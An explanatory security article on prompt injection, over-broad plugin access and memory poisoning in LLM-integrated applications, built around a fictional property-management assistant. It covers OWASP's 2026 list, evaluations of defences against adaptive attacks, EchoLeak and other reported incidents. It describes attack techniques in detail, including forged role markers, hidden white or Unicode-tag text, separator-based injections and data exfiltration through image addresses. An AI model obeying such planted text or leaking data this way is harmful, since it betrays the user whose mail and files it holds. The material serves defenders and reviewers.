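# Prompt manipulation, plugin access and stored-context leaks in applications built on language models

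## The parts of an LLM-integrated application and where each can be attacked

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time, following patterns in the text it was trained on. It can do nothing else by itself, so programmers build software around it that gathers the text the model needs, sends it to the model, and uses the output to answer users or take actions. The result is called an LLM-integrated application. Examples include customer-service chatbots, coding assistants, and the assistants that now come with mail and document suites.

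These applications share three kinds of security problems. An outsider's text can change what the model does. The functions the model can call can give it more access than the task requires. The application's stored information can leak, or an outsider can plant something false in it. Following a single request through an application makes it easier to see how these problems differ and connect.

### One request, start to finish

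Calder & Finch is a fictional firm that manages rented buildings. Its staff use an LLM assistant that reads their mail, searches the firm's shared drive, manages their calendars, browses the web and remembers their preferences. Ruth, a property manager, asks it to find out when the Mill Street boiler inspection is due and add the date to her calendar.

The model receives three things before Ruth's question. The first is a page of standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, in which the firm's IT manager explained what the assistant is for and what it should decline to discuss. The second is a set of descriptions of the functions the model may call, each with a name, a purpose and the inputs it takes. The third is the notes the application keeps on Ruth, for instance that she likes site visits before ten.

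Together these make up the context window, which is all the text the application gives the model for one reply, joined into a single sequence. The application may label where each part begins and ends, but the software vendor Respan (2026) points out that no enforced trust boundary separates them. The next section explains why a model will follow an instruction wherever it appears in that sequence. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so a chat feels continuous only because the application resends the earlier turns each time.

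Writers on this subject use "token" for two different things. Engineers measure the context window in text tokens, the words or parts of words in which a model reads and writes. A contractor's invoice might take up several hundred of them. Security people use the word for an access token, a credential that lets software act on an account, such as Ruth's mailbox, without the password. Respan means text tokens when it describes documents and messages arriving as tokens on one stream, while SC Media, a security news site, means access tokens when it passes on the advice to keep tokens out of a model's instructions.

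Ruth's question doesn't indicate where the inspection date might be, so the model has to look for it. To search the shared drive, it uses the retriever, a component that searches documents and puts the best matches into the context window. Calder & Finch has a common kind of retriever, which cut every file into passages in advance and converted each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places passages of similar meaning near one another. For each search, it converts the query in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and copies their text into the context window. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The retriever selects passages by closeness of meaning, regardless of who wrote them or whether they are true. It checks whether Ruth has permission to see them only if the builder added that check.

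The maintenance schedule in the drive gives the month but not the day, so the model calls a plugin. A plugin is any outside function the model can call; vendors also use the names tools, connectors, apps and extensions. The model makes the call by writing text that names a function and gives its inputs, here a search of Ruth's mail for the boiler at Mill Street. Ordinary code in the application reads that text, runs the search with Ruth's access token and adds the results to the context window. The model then runs again over the whole sequence, which now includes the contractor's message with the date. It writes another call, to the calendar, and the cycle repeats. One request can take many cycles, and Ruth sees only the last output.

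Many plugins now connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to plugins and data. In a March 2026 release, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026), a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance, called MCP servers the critical connection point between assistants and outside tools and data. MCP appeals to builders because it gives them one connection format for everything, but the assistant may then depend on servers the firm neither wrote nor runs. Whatever those servers send back enters the same context window as the IT manager's instructions.

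Finally, the model writes a reply and the application displays it. A chat window that renders formatting may turn an address in the reply into a link, or load an image from any server specified in the reply. If it loads an image, Ruth's computer contacts that server without her clicking anything. Reviewers can easily overlook this step because it looks like the end of the process.

After the exchange, the application may also save information from it to supply to the model in later sessions. This stored information is called memory. The application writes what it saves about Ruth to a database and pastes it into the context window next time, but the model itself does not change.

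### The map

For a security review, three facts about each part matter more than how it works internally: who can write text into it, whose authority it uses, and where its output can go. These are the facts for Calder & Finch.

| Part | Who can write text into it | Whose authority it uses | Where its output can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's instructions and function descriptions | The IT manager; plugin vendors | None of their own | The context window, in every session |
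| User's message | Ruth; the author of anything she pastes | Ruth's | The context window |
| Mail plugin | Anyone who has Ruth's address | Ruth's, over her mailbox | The context window; any recipient, if it can send |
| Retriever on the shared drive | Staff; outsiders whose files staff save there | Ruth's, or a service account that can read the whole drive | The context window |
| Calendar plugin | Anyone who can send an invitation | Ruth's, over her calendar | The context window; other attendees |
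| Web plugin | The owner of any site it visits | The firm's network connection | The context window; the site, through the address requested |
| Memory | The model, on the strength of anything in the context window | The assistant's own | The context window of later sessions |
| Reply and display | The model | Ruth's browser | Ruth's screen; any server from which the browser loads an image |

The second column lists outsiders far more often than the people who commission such assistants tend to expect. A stranger with Ruth's address can add text to the model's input, and so can a roofing company whose brochure somebody saved to the drive two years ago.

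Reading the table one row at a time understates the exposure, because every part either sends its output to the context window or takes its input from there. Someone who can write to one part therefore has some chance of influencing how the model uses all the others. A reviewer might approve the mail plugin because it only reads, and the drive because only staff can search it. The reviewer should also look for a path across rows, with an outsider in the second column of one, useful authority in the third column of another, and a way out in the last column of a third. A single row can also supply all three, as with a mail plugin that can both read and send.

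### Three weaknesses and how they chain

Prompt injection is text that makes a model do what its operator or user did not intend. It is direct when the person using the application types it, and indirect when it arrives in content the application reads. On the map, indirect injection enters wherever the second column lists an outsider. A steered model is one that is currently following an attacker's text.

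Plugin access beyond its purpose belongs in the third column. Ruth's assistant needs to read her mail to find a date. If the plugin can also send or delete mail, the assistant has powers this task doesn't need. An attacker who steers the model into using them has achieved privilege escalation, which means gaining access or powers beyond those one was granted. The assistant is then what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority.

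Stored-context weaknesses can leak material the application keeps or assembles out of the user's sight, such as the operator's instructions, the indexed drive, the saved notes and the logs. The saved notes are also open to memory poisoning, in which someone causes the application to store false facts or instructions that affect later sessions.

Suppose a stranger sends Ruth what looks like a quotation for roof repairs, with instructions for her assistant in the message. When she asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the message enters the context window, and if the model follows the instructions, the first harm is a misleading summary. But the model can also search the shared drive, so it looks up the landlords' bank details, which the stranger could never have opened, and sends them out by mail or inside a web address. This is exfiltration, moving data to a place where an attacker can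 read it. Before the session ends, the model also saves a note, recorded as one of Ruth's preferences, that the roofing company has changed its account number and that she has approved the change. If she asks where to send the roofer's payment some weeks later, the assistant could use that note to give her the false account number, even though the original message has long been deleted.

Injected text steers the model, plugins give it the authority to act, and memory makes the effect last. Respan lists nearly the same conditions as making prompt injection worse than a nuisance in a chat window: trusted and untrusted text share one context window, the application executes real actions, and memory persists from one session to the next.

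The attack can also fail at any step. If no plugin sends data out and the display loads nothing from outside, the steered model can still mislead Ruth but has no obvious way to send out the bank details. If Ruth has to confirm each saved note, and actually reads it, the effect probably ends with the session. Builders can block some steps much more reliably than others. As of autumn 2026, they have no complete fix for the first step, in which the model follows the stranger's text. Jason Soroko of the security firm Sectigo told ReversingLabs that every available measure lowers the probability of injection without bringing it to zero.

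Some failures don't require the whole chain, or an attacker. If the retriever searches with an account that can read the entire drive, Ruth may ask about holiday cover and receive a passage from the payroll file.

### The same weaknesses in the OWASP list

Buyers and auditors will usually meet these problems under the headings of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of risks. OWASP (2026) published the 2026 edition on 3 August. The list has no legal force, but Respan observes that auditors and large customers treat OWASP's material as a baseline. Five of the ten entries directly concern the parts of an application covered in this section.

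| Place in 2026 | Entry | Place in 2025 | Where it arises at Calder & Finch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | 1 | Mail, web pages, invitations, saved files, stored notes |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | Replies, inputs to plugins, logs |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | 6 | A mail plugin that can send when reading would do |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | 7, as System Prompt Leakage | Operator's instructions, function descriptions |
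| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | The retriever; memory, if the application searches it the same way |

The prompt injection entry covers instructions even when the user cannot see them, and the 2026 edition extended it to instructions hidden in images and audio.

Sensitive information disclosure means confidential data reaching an unauthorised channel. According to Respan's summary, OWASP counts many channels besides the reply, including plugin inputs, logs, and side signals such as response time. Plugin inputs are worth checking early at Calder & Finch. If the assistant searches the web for a tenant's name and the word "arrears", the search company learns something about the tenant, even if the reply to Ruth reveals nothing confidential.

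OWASP traces excessive agency to too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy, each of which has a different remedy. A calendar plugin that can delete other people's meetings has too much functionality. A retriever whose account can read the whole drive has too many permissions. An application that sends mail before anyone has looked at it has too much autonomy, and narrowing the plugin's permissions would not help if the plugin is meant to send mail.

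The entry on hidden context exposure replaced one that covered only the system prompt. It also covers function descriptions, policy text that the retriever supplies, and anything else the application puts in the context window without showing the user. A leaked function description may do no harm by itself. But according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the security vendor Invicti's reading of the document, OWASP treats such exposure as an amplifier because an attacker who knows which functions exist and what rules govern them can write a more precise injection. OWASP's severity scale therefore runs from informational to critical. According to SC Media, OWASP advises assuming that outsiders can discover this text, keeping credentials out of it, and never relying on it as the only control over who may do what.

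Vector and embedding weaknesses affect the retriever. Attacks exploit the similarity search, so they can succeed even when the retrieved passage contains no instruction. SC Media describes a service shared by several customers, where an attacker may infer information about another customer's documents even though the login controls work as designed.

Neither plugins nor memory has its own heading in the OWASP list. The 2023 edition had an entry called Insecure Plugin Design, but OWASP has since split its contents between Excessive Agency, which covers what a plugin may do, and Supply Chain, which covers where it came from. Memory poisoning falls partly under Prompt Injection and partly under Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. A reviewer therefore has to look for each under two headings. Entry numbers also change between editions. LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition and means Unbounded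 Consumption (uncontrolled computing costs) in the 2026 edition, so a questionnaire that cites a number without a year is ambiguous.

The document uses a separate model, rather than the ranking, to show the order in which things go wrong. The Swiss site DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes this model as a target with three rings. The outer ring holds the points of entry, which are prompt injection, the supply chain, and the poisoning of data or models. The middle ring holds the amplifiers, which include excessive agency, hidden context and the vector weaknesses. The centre holds the harms, which are leaked data, runaway consumption and misinformation. The model fits the first part of Ruth's story well but the ending less well, because a false note in memory returns to the outer ring as a new point of entry in the next session.

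It is also unclear whether Ruth's assistant belongs on this list. OWASP now limits the list to models that serve as a component inside an application. A companion list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP first published in December 2025, covers models that act as agents, with functions to call, memory between sessions and downstream consequences. Calder & Finch's assistant fits every part of that description. OWASP recommends reading both lists for borderline cases.

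### What the ranking rests on

Earlier editions ranked the risks only by a vote of practitioners. For 2026, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It built classifiers to read them and found 6,639 with enough detail to sort. The vote then carried 75% of the weight and the incidents 25%. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the project leads chose this split so that "one noisy year of data" would not overturn practitioners' judgement. The incident data can still move an entry by a tier when it differs sharply from the vote.

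The practitioner vote and the incident count gave similar rankings for excessive agency, which rose three places. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, as they had for the two previous editions, but it would not have made the top ten by incident count alone. Given the weights used, its first place is in effect a result of the vote.

OWASP calls the discrepancy a defence effect. It argues that teams work hard to block injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database and the count understates the risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's passage. Invicti goes further and takes the low count as a sign that the defences are working.

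The argument is plausible, and it has precedents in other fields, where well-guarded hazards cause few accidents. But it explains the low count after the fact, and the count can't test it, because the count would also be low if injection were seldom worth an attacker's trouble, or if it were common but victims rarely noticed. Victims could easily miss a case like Ruth's, where the only visible trace is a slightly odd summary. Classification may also affect the count, since an injection that leaks bank details could be classed as a disclosure, and a brief public record may include only the leak.

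Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are getting better at detecting them. This seems to conflict slightly with the idea that defences work, but both can be true if the software around the model provides the protection. If the model provides it, one would expect the number of publicly reported attacks to be growing.

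More fundamentally, the incident counts for all ten entries cannot be converted to rates, because nobody knows how many applications were running, how many attacks they faced, or how many of those attacks failed. The sources also record different things. A vulnerability database typically lists flaws that somebody found and reported, perhaps before anyone exploited them, and each flaw may affect one installation or millions. Harm databases list events that hurt someone and probably favour failures that the public can see, such as a chatbot's confident wrong answer, which could partly explain why misinformation stood near the top of the record but near the bottom of the vote.

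Advait Patel, a security engineer whom ReversingLabs also interviewed, said that the vote measures what practitioners are worried about and focused on, while the incidents show what has caused harm. Some of the project's supporters also sell protection against the risks on the list; OWASP (2026) names several such sponsors in its release of 2 September. This is ordinary in security standards work and does not make the ranking wrong, but it is a reason to want other evidence, from documented attacks on named products and from tests that report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal under stated conditions. For Calder & Finch, the ten headings are a fair checklist of what to examine, but their order does not indicate how likely each failure is in the firm's own assistant.

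## How text the application reads becomes an instruction

When Ruth asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the application's code holds each piece of text as a separate message with a role: system for the IT manager's instructions, user for what Ruth typed, assistant for the model's earlier replies, and tool for whatever a plugin sent back. The roofing company's message has the tool role, which labels it as outside material. These messages are converted to another form before the model receives them, and most of the difficulty in stopping prompt injection comes from that conversion.

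### From separate messages to one sequence

A library function joins the messages into a single string, following a pattern called the chat template. It puts a short marker before each message to show whose turn is starting, and another where the turn ends. A program called a tokeniser then splits the string into tokens and replaces each one with a number. The markers usually have reserved numbers that ordinary text should never produce. The model receives one long sequence of numbers, with the roofer's message somewhere in the middle.

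The model uses every number in that row in the same way to predict the next text token. Nothing switches it into a safer mode after a tool marker. The markers matter because the developer trained the model on many conversations in which the right response obeyed the text after a system or user marker and treated the text after a tool marker as material to work on. The model usually follows this pattern, but it also learned other habits, such as continuing a task when given a plausible reason for the next step. If the roofer's message offers such a reason, these habits conflict, and no mechanism guarantees that the model will treat the message only as material to work on.

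### Why the database fix doesn't carry over

Database programmers met a similar problem decades ago and solved it. A website that looks up tenants by name might insert the typed name directly into a command written in SQL, the language most databases accept. A visitor can then change the command by typing a fragment of SQL instead of a name, which is called SQL injection. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program first sends the command with a blank where the name belongs, and the database interprets it. The program sends the name separately, and the database uses it only as a value to look for, so nothing the visitor types can alter the command.

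In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating prompt injection like SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C explains that a database engine handles instructions and data differently by design, while a model only predicts the next text token, so a programmer can't leave the equivalent of a blank for data. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection was, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for an LLM.

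This argument depends on how current models work and might not hold for a future architecture. For now, though, no setting or add-on product does for a prompt what a parameterised query does for SQL. David C also points out that attacks on databases peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on SQL and before most of them had applied the fix. He expects a similar wave of breaches if builders add models to everything without designing for injection.

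### Faults that ordinary code can fix

Some failures happen before the model does anything, and builders can fix these, or most of each one.

If a developer assembles the string by hand and pastes in a document containing the exact characters of a real role marker, a tokeniser that recognises markers anywhere in the string will give those characters the reserved number. The model then receives the outsider's next sentence as a genuine turn from the operator. The developer can prevent this by converting outside text with marker recognition switched off and adding the real markers afterwards. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *SecPO* that a well-written library, such as OpenAI's Harmony, ensures that no message can change its own role. An application that uses such a library properly does not have this flaw.

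An attacker can still write text that resembles a marker, or a fake assistant reply that seems to finish the user's task, followed by a new task. The tokeniser correctly handles all of this as ordinary text, but the model may treat the imitation as genuine.

Text can be hidden from people in two ways, which need different remedies. The first is through formatting, such as white letters on a white page. An application that extracts the words from a PDF or web page normally discards colour and size, so the model receives the hidden text in the same form as the visible text. The second is through the characters themselves. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes "tag" characters that mirror the English alphabet but are invisible on most screens. Some models can read sentences written in them.

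An application can delete the tag characters with almost no loss, since their main remaining use is in a few flag emoji. Other invisible characters need more care, because Persian and several Indian scripts use some of them for correct spelling. White text is harder still to filter, because a program has to work out what a person would see on the page and compare that with the text it extracted. No general fix exists for invisible characters or white text, so each application has to clean its own inputs.

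Long sessions cause a different fault. The context window has a maximum length, and when a conversation exceeds it, the application must remove some text. Code that removes the oldest text first will remove the IT manager's instructions, because they came first. Ruth's assistant then still has the roofer's message but not the rule about how to treat it.

Many applications avoid this by asking the model to summarise the earlier turns, but the summary may not record who wrote what. A request that arrived in the roofer's email can reappear as a settled fact ("invoices now go to the new address"), perhaps under a role that the model has learned to obey. Builders can prevent the loss of instructions by keeping them outside the conversation and inserting them in full at every call. They can reduce the confusion over sources, though not eliminate it, by summarising outside material separately and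 keeping its tool label.

### Direct and indirect injection

Direct and indirect injection differ mainly in whose permissions the attacker gains. If Ruth types an injection herself, she can make the assistant misbehave, but she gains little unless it has access to something she doesn't, such as the operator's hidden instructions or an account that can read the whole drive. A stranger who emails her an injection starts with no access and gains hers. Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse.

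When a user pastes a paragraph from a website into a question, an outsider wrote the text, but the application puts it in the user role, which the model normally treats as a source of instructions. Chen and colleagues count pasted text as untrusted, but their defence, like most, works only if the application marks it that way for the model, and few chat boxes give users a way to indicate which text they pasted.

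Early discussion of prompt injection mostly concerned attacks by the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) named indirect injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Text hidden on that page made the assistant try to trick the user into revealing personal details. In their own test applications, they also showed an injected email assistant passing the attack on to the user's contacts. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, also allowed indirect injection.

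Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, studied commercial products with only the access an ordinary user has. They first tried known attacks on ten applications and had little success, partly because the applications treated user input as data to process. So they built HouYi, a tool that assembles an injection from three parts: text that fits what the application expects, a separator that leads the model to treat its earlier instructions as finished, and the attacker's request. HouYi examined each response and revised its attempt. It succeeded against 31 of 36 applications, and ten vendors, including Notion, confirmed the findings. The separator serves the same purpose as a forged role marker but is written in plain language, so a safe tokeniser doesn't stop it. The tests used products and models from 2023, so the results are little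 guide to today's success rate.

In *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) study a threat most reviews overlook, in which the application's own developer, or somebody who controls its database, alters the user's question on its way to the model or the answer on its way back. A shopper who asks for neutral advice might get a recommendation the attacker has arranged. In applications using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, these attacks produced biased, toxic and false answers despite OpenAI's moderation. The researchers' remedy relied on digital signatures to reveal changes made between the user and the model. Training a model to trust the operator's role doesn't protect against this attacker, who writes under that role, so a buyer has to judge the supplier, as with any software.

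### Three defences and what each assumes

Marking shows the model where outside text begins and ends. Spotlighting separates trusted from outside text with special delimiters and adds an instruction about how to treat each. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model reads the request last. David C reports that Microsoft found marking made injection harder, and that even simple tags around outside content can help. Marking takes little effort, and builders should do it. But it relies on the assumption that attacks draw the model away from the user's task. An injection that presents itself as a required step in that task does not, and repeating the task may even make the injection more convincing.

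Some developers try to train the model itself to rank the sources of its instructions. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's version, in which the operator's instructions outrank the user's and both outrank anything a plugin returns. For Meta-SecAlign, a defence that Chen helped to develop, the trainers take an ordinary question with an accompanying document, plant an unrelated instruction at the beginning or end of the document, and reward the model for preferring the answer that ignores that instruction. This assumes that the application labels every text with the right role and that real attacks resemble the ones in the training set.

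Detectors are separate programs, often small language models, that examine incoming text and block whatever looks like an injection. They rely on injections looking different from ordinary text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes an injection that got past a detector, a note saying that company policy required deleting a particular file whenever somebody moved a meeting. Plenty of genuine office mail sounds like that, so a detector strict enough to catch the note would also block much of that mail. Lists of forbidden phrases do worse, because an attacker can keep rewording a request.

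The timing of detection matters too. Manus, a commercial AI agent, detected hidden instructions in a Gmail message and warned the owner. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, researchers at Salt Labs disguised a harmless test program in an obscure style of JavaScript, and Manus decoded and ran it before warning the owner. The company has since patched that route.

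The detector MELON runs each request twice, the second time replacing the user's question with a plain request to summarise. If the same function call appears in both runs, the outside text must have caused it. The design relies on attackers not knowing about the second run, because one who does can write an injection that tells the model not to make the malicious call when summarising. But an attacker may not need this knowledge, since Nasr and colleagues found that an automated search that used no information about MELON often produced, by chance, text that triggered the malicious call only in the first run.

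### What happened when attackers adapted

Until late 2025, the published attack success rates against these defences were often near zero. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that the tests were flawed because most used a fixed list of old attacks. A defence could learn to block those attacks without getting better at stopping new ones.

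Researchers attacked 12 published defences, some against injection and some against jailbreaks, using a method chosen to suit each one. Every method repeatedly proposed an attack, scored the result and kept what worked. One version calculated its changes from the model's internals, another used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, and a third had a language model generate variations of promising texts. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

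| Defence | Method | Attack success rate once the attacker adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Marking or repetition | Above 95% for each |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detector | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| MELON | Comparison of two runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

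Spotlighting and sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of fixed attacks, and the reported rate for Meta-SecAlign was 2%. When people and the automated search attacked the same subset of scenarios, the people collectively succeeded every time and the search succeeded 69% of the time.

Each rate is the share of scenarios in which a determined attacker eventually found a text that worked, after many tries with feedback. The 96% rate for Meta-SecAlign therefore doesn't mean that 96 in every 100 malicious emails will work against it. Against the detectors, the feedback included the detector's confidence score, which a stranger writing to Ruth wouldn't get. But if her assistant is a commercial product, the stranger can probably buy a copy and practise on it. The defences also faced different tests, as Nasr and colleagues caution, so the table can't show that PIGuard is better than Protect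 AI.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) later found the same gap, with smaller numbers. On a small Qwen model, the most successful attack on each of several defences worked 21.7% of the time on average when attacks were fixed and 41.8% when they were adaptive. The paper attributes this partly to defences that judge each piece of incoming text by itself, without checking whether the resulting action serves the user's request.

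Chen and colleagues offer the strongest reply from the training side, and it begins with a flaw in Meta-SecAlign. The training rewarded good answers but also penalised the model for drifting away from how the original, undefended model responded to the same injected document. Trainers use that penalty to keep a model useful. Here it also pulled the model back towards obeying injections. Chen and colleagues then worked out what an ideal model would do. Given an injected document, it would answer as if the injection were missing. Given a clean one, it would answer just as the undefended model does. Combining the two gives

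*ideal response to the injected document = undefended model's response to the clean document*

and the trainers already have everything on the right-hand side, because they made each injected document from a clean one. SecPO measures drift from that response instead. It also trains on much harder attacks: another model proposes eight injections at a time for 30 rounds, and the strongest of the 240 goes into training.

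SecPO's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks in which planted text is meant to trigger a malicious function call. With 800 adaptive attempts per task, attacks succeeded on 78.8% of tasks against a Qwen model with Meta-SecAlign's training and on 8.8%, or about seven tasks out of 80, against one with SecPO's. Average scores on six tests of ordinary ability barely changed. This improvement weakens any claim that training can't help, but the developers measured it themselves, with the model's reasoning mode switched off, and they assumed that the application always labels outside text correctly.

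Whether an injection succeeds also depends on who is attacking. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a report from Google DeepMind, used 16 cooperating agents to search for injections, with shared notes and up to 320 tries per scenario. In each of the 100 scenarios, the agents tried to make the target model call a function unrelated to the user's request, such as logging somebody's blood pressure while booking a tutor. With its outside protections switched off, Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario when the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked it with 150 tries. When Argon attacked itself, it resisted in 87% of scenarios with 150 tries and 66% with 320.

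Kurakin and colleagues deliberately chose mostly harmless goals, to separate the ability to ignore outside instructions from the ability to recognise harm. A model that will log a blood pressure might still refuse to send bank details to a stranger. In a smaller trial against an older Gemini model with Google's surrounding defences on, their attacks succeeded in six of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. A robustness score depends partly on the attacker used, so it can go out of date when a better attacker appears, even if the application hasn't changed.

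*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) accepts that strengthening a single detector brings diminishing returns. It proposes combining unrelated signals, such as where a text came from and whether different models disagree about it, so that an attacker would have to defeat them all at once. Nasr and colleagues found that stacking detectors didn't stop their attacks, but most of the detectors they tested were small classifiers trained on similar examples. Their result therefore doesn't rule out the proposal, which still needs an adaptive test of its own.

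*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary code checked each reply before delivery, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. This check works because the programmer knows in advance what a leak looks like, but it does not stop the model from obeying an injected instruction, such as one to delete a calendar entry.

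### Injection outside the laboratory

In December 2026, a developer using Alibaba Cloud's official tool for managing cloud services from the command line found that some of his queries were returning about 7,000 bytes of English text, addressed to the AI agent running them, instead of data. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the text contained a request for the agent to send back the computer's login name, the developer's email address, and the agent's instructions and list of functions.

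Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the text, which it called a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by frequent requests. It said it would stop returning such messages as prompts. The developer's tests complicate that explanation a little. According to IT之家's *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入*, a Chinese news report, the text came back whenever a request carried the tool's exact identifying string, and changing the version number in that string restored normal responses. Another forum user couldn't reproduce any of these results. Nothing published shows that an agent complied with the text.

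The case matters to a reviewer because every conventional check passed. The tool was official, the connection was encrypted, and the certificate was Alibaba's. Those checks verify who sent a text, but a known supplier can still send an instruction the user never wanted.

The court cases involve much cruder attempts. In July 2026 Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit, filed a motion with tiny white text telling any AI model that processed it to agree with him. Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, reports that the court noticed odd white space on the page. The court used no AI to process filings, so the text had no effect. Judge Walter Spader Jr. sanctioned Elliott anyway, ending his right to file electronically and requiring him to bring his papers in person. According to Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden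 “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings*, the judge reasoned that the attempt was itself an abuse because it addressed the decision-maker through a channel the other side couldn't see.

Elliott called the hidden text an audit of the court's systems. This excuse has the same flaw as one some academics offered in 2025, when reporters found hidden text in preprints asking AI reviewers for praise. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* reports that Zhicheng Lin, who studied 18 such manuscripts, argued that a trap for lazy reviewers would tell the model to refuse the job, but these asked for a good review.

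Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One* describes how, in May 2026, a Brazilian labour court's AI system flagged an instruction hidden in a filing before the model processed the document. The court fined the two lawyers responsible about US$16,000. Screening can therefore catch a clumsy attempt, and many real attempts are clumsy. The same article recounts a December 2025 test in which researchers targeted Vincent, a legal research assistant from vLex. Text disguised as a witness's words made a false login page appear over the chat. vLex fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

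None of this gives a rate of successful attacks. The closest figure to a count of attempts comes from a study of 196,682 résumés, cited by Search Engine Journal, which found hidden injections in roughly 1%. That is around 2,000 applicants in one channel, so a lack of attempts is a less plausible reason for the small number of injections in incident databases. There is also some evidence that agents act on such text outside tests. TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’* reports that in October 2026 investigators were tracking unknown agents that kept querying a Chinese map service. The investigators added invisible text to a website, describing a help service for agents, and messages began to arrive. The agents were still selective, and one explained its task but declined to reveal details of its system.

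### What a reviewer should check

At Calder & Finch, a reviewer can carry out the first four of these checks in an afternoon, given access to the application's logs.

1. Ask for the exact string sent to the model for one real request, after the chat template. Find each passage an outsider could have written and see which role it sits under. Include a request into which somebody has pasted text.
2. Put a harmless copy of the model's own role markers into a test document and confirm that the tokeniser treats them as ordinary characters.
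3. Send in a PDF, a web page and an email that each contain a harmless hidden sentence, once in white type and once in tag characters. Check whether the sentence reaches the context window.
4. Run a conversation past the length limit. The operator's instructions should still be there in full, and the summary should still show which statements came from outside.
5. Ask the vendor what its attack success rate measures: whether the attacks were fixed or adaptive, how many tries the attacker had, which model did the attacking, and which other protections were on. David C advises caution with any product that claims to *stop* prompt injection.
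6. Assume that one message gets through anyway, and list the functions the model could call at that moment. David C puts the worst case as what would happen if the attacker had those functions directly, and for Ruth's assistant that means her mailbox, her calendar and the shared drive.

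## How data leaves through links, previews and background services

Suppose the roofing company's message has got through, and Ruth's assistant has the landlords' bank details in its context window. The stranger can't see those details until some other piece of software sends them out. Most assistants contain several pieces of software that will do so, because their builders assumed that showing or saving a model's output is harmless.

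A web address can carry data because almost any text can follow the server's name. When a browser loads an image, it sends the full address to the server, whose owner can read it in a log. If a manipulated model writes an image address that ends in an account number, the browser sends the number to the server when it tries to load the image, even if the image doesn't exist. A link sends data the same way once somebody clicks it. Chat programs that build previews and scanners that inspect saved files also visit addresses, often without anyone asking them to.

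Attacks of this kind predate the best-known cases. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office suite, that a researcher reported in early 2024. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link as invisible characters. The attack worked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon responded to a similar weakness in its Amazon Q assistant by no longer rendering links.

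### EchoLeak, control by control

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of the security firm Aim Security, found a way to get data out of Copilot without the user clicking anything. It named the flaw EchoLeak, which is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025) gives the discoverers' account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, later matched each step of the attack to the control that should have stopped it. They worked from public information and did not reproduce the attack.

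The attacker sends an employee one email, and the attack works only if Copilot retrieves it when the employee asks about something else. "Zero-click" therefore means only that the victim does nothing unusual. Aim Labs wrote a long email whose many sections were each headed with a common office topic, such as leave or onboarding, so that a question about any of them might lead Copilot to retrieve it. Ravia reports that this worked for various topics but gives no success rate. The attack then got past five controls.

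1. Microsoft's injection detector passed the email, which read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an assistant.
2. Copilot deleted links to outside sites from its replies. But Markdown, the notation it uses for formatting, has two ways of writing a link, one with the address beside the words and one with the address on a separate line. The filter recognised only the first. The attack now worked if the user clicked.
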